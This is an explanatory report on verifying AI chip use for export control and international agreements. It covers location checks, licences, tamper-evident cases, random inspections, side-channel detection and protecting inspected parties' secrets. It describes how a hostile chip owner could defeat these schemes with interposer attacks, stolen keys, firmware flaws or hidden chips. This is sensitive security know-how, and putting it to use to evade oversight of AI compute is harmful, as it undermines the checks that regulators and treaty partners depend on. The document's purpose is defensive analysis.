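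CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, replies that NVIDIA has publicly called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the industry's demand for global testing before any law takes effect, arguing that companies have little reason to deploy the technology globally without a law. Google already uses a similar system to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. CAIS Action Fund also notes that the bill would allow inspections instead for data centres with no outside connection.

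NVIDIA's security argument is strongest against licensing, which lets someone other than the owner stop a chip. An attacker who gained that ability could shut down hospitals or power companies that depend on AI. A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it needs no off switch and no access to the customer's data.

Location software can also collect other data. Fleet Intelligence sends power and performance readings to NVIDIA, which could reveal something about a customer's work. A customer in a country that distrusts the United States might reasonably accept a timed signature but object to a continuous record of its activity. A law could require the signature without requiring the activity record.

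## Would the known attacks defeat those schemes?

The known attacks would defeat a scheme that relied only on today's confidential computing, if the owner was free to open the server. They would be much harder to carry out against a scheme that also tied each key to one listed chip, sealed the hardware and sent inspectors. These extra measures matter because governance has to guard against the server's owner, a threat that the designers of confidential computing mostly left out.

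### The owner as the adversary

The holder of a chip in the cloud is usually a company with a guarded building and a reputation to lose. In governance, the holder may be the party under inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that the users could then be the attackers, with strong economic or military reasons to tamper. The holder may even be a state with its own laboratories, able to keep the chip for years.

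Rowhammer and the timing leaks between MIG partitions matter less when the adversary is the machine's owner, because they help one tenant against another and an owner already controls the whole machine. Interposer attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop matter much more. They need someone who can open the server and control its operating system, and an owner can do both. Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope, and Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA also excludes advanced physical attacks, but an inspector has to assume that the owner will try interposer attacks.

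The owner also decides when to install updates. A cloud company has a commercial reason to fix a flaw, but an owner who wants to cheat has a reason to leave it unfixed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each operating licence should state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops working. As with licences, the chip could require several parties to approve each update.

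New firmware can't repair a flaw in the circuits, so the chips themselves would need replacing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Not every owner is a hostile state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes three kinds of adversary:

- Companies avoiding fees or reports would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and secure start-up can largely address.
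- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically.
- States could take chips apart in specialist laboratories, or tamper with them before delivery.

Petrie and Aarne think existing confidential computing may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it. They don't think it would withstand a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

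### Which failures affect which function

The table compares the four functions with the kinds of failure researchers have published. "Serious" means the failure could make the result unreliable, not that anyone has broken a working scheme.

| Function | Stolen keys | Physical access to host memory | Firmware flaws | Timing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Serious | Serious if the check relies on the CPU | Serious | Little effect |
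| Type of work | Serious | Serious if the CPU helps to produce the record | Serious | Little effect on the record, but a risk to the owner's secrets |
| Licence | Serious for the issuer's key | Little effect if the usage counter is inside the chip | Serious | Little effect |
| Connections | Serious | Little direct effect | Serious | Little effect |

A location check depends on the chip's key staying in the chip. TEE.fail extracted keys from CPUs, not GPUs, so it did not break a location check that the GPU signs by itself. One TEE.fail demonstration borrowed a distant GPU's report, but that would not pass a timed check because the extra distance would delay the response.

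Records of the type of work a chip did are more exposed. They have to show which software ran and which chip ran it. DDRop undermined evidence of the software, and TEE.fail undermined evidence of the chip. An inspector therefore shouldn't accept a record just because its signature is valid.

**Licences.** An owner who extracts a chip's own key still can't issue licences. A flaw in the firmware that checks the licence is the more serious danger. Licensing added to existing chips through new firmware would also depend on security features that NVIDIA designed for other purposes. RAND's 2024 report, which Ansari quotes, says these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

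Limits on connections rely on keys and firmware too, but they could also fail without any attack on the hardware. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such run, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, a chip could stay within its connection speed limit and still be used in a forbidden training run.

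### One broken chip or thousands

Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A scheme against projects of that size can tolerate a few broken chips, as long as breaking one chip does not break the others.

A scheme fails on all chips at once if an attacker obtains a secret they all depend on, such as the licence issuer's signing key, or finds a flaw in firmware they all run. TEE.fail showed that accepting any genuine key without checking which chip it belongs to is just as dangerous.

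If each chip has its own secret, and the verifier checks which chip is answering, the owner has to repeat the attack for every chip. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A state could do more damage by adding a hidden weakness at the design stage or in the factory, since the weakness would be in every chip from that production run.

Ansari's argument is convincing for attacks that need a laboratory, but less so for cheap ones such as DDRop. Inspection is the better protection against DDRop, because the attack leaves a device in every altered server.

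Stealing a chip's key may leave no evidence. The verifier could limit the damage with a register that links each chip's unique key to its declared site, much like Apple's ledger of the machines in Private Cloud Compute. If a key appeared in two places, or was used to sign for more work than one chip could do, the verifier would revoke it and send an inspector. The owner could then use a stolen key to vouch for no more than one chip's worth of work, and the verifier could revoke that key without shutting down every chip of the same model. But the verifier can't revoke a key until something suggests that the owner has stolen it. The register also has to be accurate, which takes inspections.

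### Seals and self-disabling cases

A tamper-evident case shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip. Some designs derive the key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls of the case, so cutting the mesh destroys the key.

Ansari recommends the tamper-evident approach and compares it to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough to verify how an owner has used its chips. But it can't guarantee how the owner will use them in future, because a state that has decided to leave an agreement openly no longer cares whether inspectors find broken seals. That guarantee requires a case that disables the chip before the owner can get inside.

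Such a case is harder to build, and an accidental trigger would destroy an expensive chip. When they wrote their report, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS-140, the US standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current cases, though the cost per device is unknown.

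An AI accelerator chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the case without leaving an opening that an attacker could use. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. A case around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it holds more parts, so a repair is more likely to be needed. One answer is to include spare chips and leave the case closed when a few fail.

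Seals can fail too. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that attackers could apparently defeat, but they think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed across a large part of a data centre. They suggest adding cameras and other layers of protection.

### Inspections and random sampling

Random sampling can find altered chips just as it can find records of a secret training run, even if inspectors sometimes miss the signs of tampering. With a large number of chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

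1 − (1 − share altered × chance of noticing)^(chips inspected)

Suppose that the owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips and that inspectors notice tampering half the time. If they examine 300 chips, the result is:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A second visit with a fresh sample raises the chance of detection to about 95%. If the owner has altered only ten chips, two visits have about a 3% chance of finding any of them. Sampling is therefore likely to catch the large violations that matter most, but likely to miss small ones.

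Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, cites as a precedent for intrusive inspections the right of one state to request an inspection of any site in another's territory. But Soviet objections to such inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

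Seals and sampling don't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can watch known chips and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them.

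An owner could evade these schemes by hiding chips that are already in use, without breaking a seal or stealing a key. Epoch AI, a research institute, identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but its catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones, such as a site with a few thousand chips.

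### Several independent checks

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features in the AI chips
- devices that record traffic between the chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

Three independent checks that each missed a violation 30% of the time would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Checks that share a weak point don't offer this benefit. For example, having both a CPU report and a GPU report did not protect customers against TEE.fail.

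Devices outside the accelerator avoid some of its weaknesses. Inspectors can add them to existing chips, and their designers can put security ahead of speed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the traffic of a group of AI machines for later checking. The design is only schematic, and the gateway would not detect undeclared machines elsewhere. Baker and colleagues warn that precise measurements might require a sensor or recorder for every chip, and therefore millions of devices.

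Checks that depend on people need the least new technology. A secret project with thousands of chips has many staff, any of whom might talk. How well these checks work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

### Cost and time

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines the checks governments could introduce soonest on where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. US export officials, exporters or approved auditors could carry out these checks.

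| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks in software | Under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers | Ansari |
| Near-term checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Tamper-evident case | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Independent project to develop a working flexHEG system | $10 million to $100 million | Petrie and Aarne |
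| Trustworthy counters of a chip's calculations | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| flexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI | Petrie and Aarne |

The last estimate is measured from when a chipmaker begins serious work. If one began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones in frontier AI between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed it as needing research and development. For the next several years, any scheme will have to work mostly with chips not designed for it, which makes seals, inspections and outside sensors more important than ideal chips.

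### Physical signals as evidence

Monfared and colleagues got their clearest results from the test that checks whether data is still in the GPU's own memory:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data.
2. At unpredictable times, it sends fresh random numbers and asks for a calculation that has to read the stored data in an irregular order.
3. If a large model has pushed some of the data out to host memory, the GPU has to fetch it from there, and the answer takes longer.

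On an H100 with 60 GB of stored data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A 72-billion-parameter model caused a visible delay because it did not fit in memory alongside the data.

The test used little extra power and barely slowed other work, but it took up most of the chip's memory. It would therefore be better suited to an agreement to keep chips idle than to one that allowed them to run large models. The continuous puzzles needed less memory but slowed the language models.

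Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for deciding that an owner had cheated or report rates of false alarms or missed violations. The results are promising enough to justify a closer look, but not to justify accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, did measure error rates, though for a different purpose. Their system protects a GPU's user from outside attackers. It records the performance counters during a trusted run of a program, splits the recording into short sections, and compares later runs with it section by section. These are the average results:

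| Interference with the program | GPU | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting it to other code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing its memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Short programs were harder to check because the counters took too few readings. For one sorting program, the system detected 87% of attacks and raised false alarms in 25% of normal runs. Running other programs on the same GPU also made the readings match the trusted recording less closely. A hardware version could take readings more often and slowed programs by only 4.6% on average, but the researchers tested it only in a simulation of a much older GPU.

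A verifier could use the same approach to check whether a program ran as declared. But ShadowScope assumes nobody can tamper with the counters, and on current GPUs the owner can. The counters would need protection from the owner, such as a sealed case and firmware the owner can't change.

False alarms would also be a problem on a large scale. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are running something undeclared, and that a check detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

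correct alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false alarms: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

About two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Repeating the check would remove many of them if the errors were random, but not if some legitimate programs regularly looked suspicious.

Ansari describes another approach, in which classifiers recognise AI training from power, network and processor readings. They reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

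### Protecting the inspected party's secrets

A country or company may refuse inspections that could expose its prompts or weights. A meter for a whole building reveals little about a particular prompt, but a device that records traffic between machines may capture activations and KV caches.

Baker and colleagues suggest doing the sensitive checks, such as repeating part of a training run, on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure:

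1. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results.
2. The inspected party controls what leaves the site. It can block radio signals, supervise the operators and search them for storage devices.
3. The computers run the agreed tests on the inspected party's data.
4. Only a short result leaves, such as "pass" or "fail".

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit. A thousand results a day would add up to about 46 kB in a year, which is far too little to steal a large model's weights but enough for a long prompt or many encryption keys, so limiting the amount of data is not enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party also compare the results with what it expects. The inspected party could also keep keys and users' prompts out of the cluster wherever the test doesn't need them.

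Sensors and recording devices could hide tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, public designs, with no internet connection. The inspected party could scan the devices and take a random sample apart.

It could also accompany inspectors throughout their visits, as countries do in nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. IAEA staff have a legal duty of confidentiality and, according to the draft treaty's commentary, face criminal penalties for leaks.

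A device that records traffic helps a verifier only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. NVLink encryption and confidential mode therefore make verification harder, while also protecting the owner from spies.

flexHEG is meant to resolve this, because its secure processor would check the data before encrypting it for the journey to other chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the device could require encryption of model weights before they leave it, which would also make them harder to steal. The inspected party would still need to be sure that the processor was not a spying device, and the verifier that the owner had not altered it. The designers therefore want the whole system to be open source, so that both sides can examine it.

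According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already used existing confidential computing to run safety tests on AI models, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot kept each side's information private, but all the participants wanted it to work.
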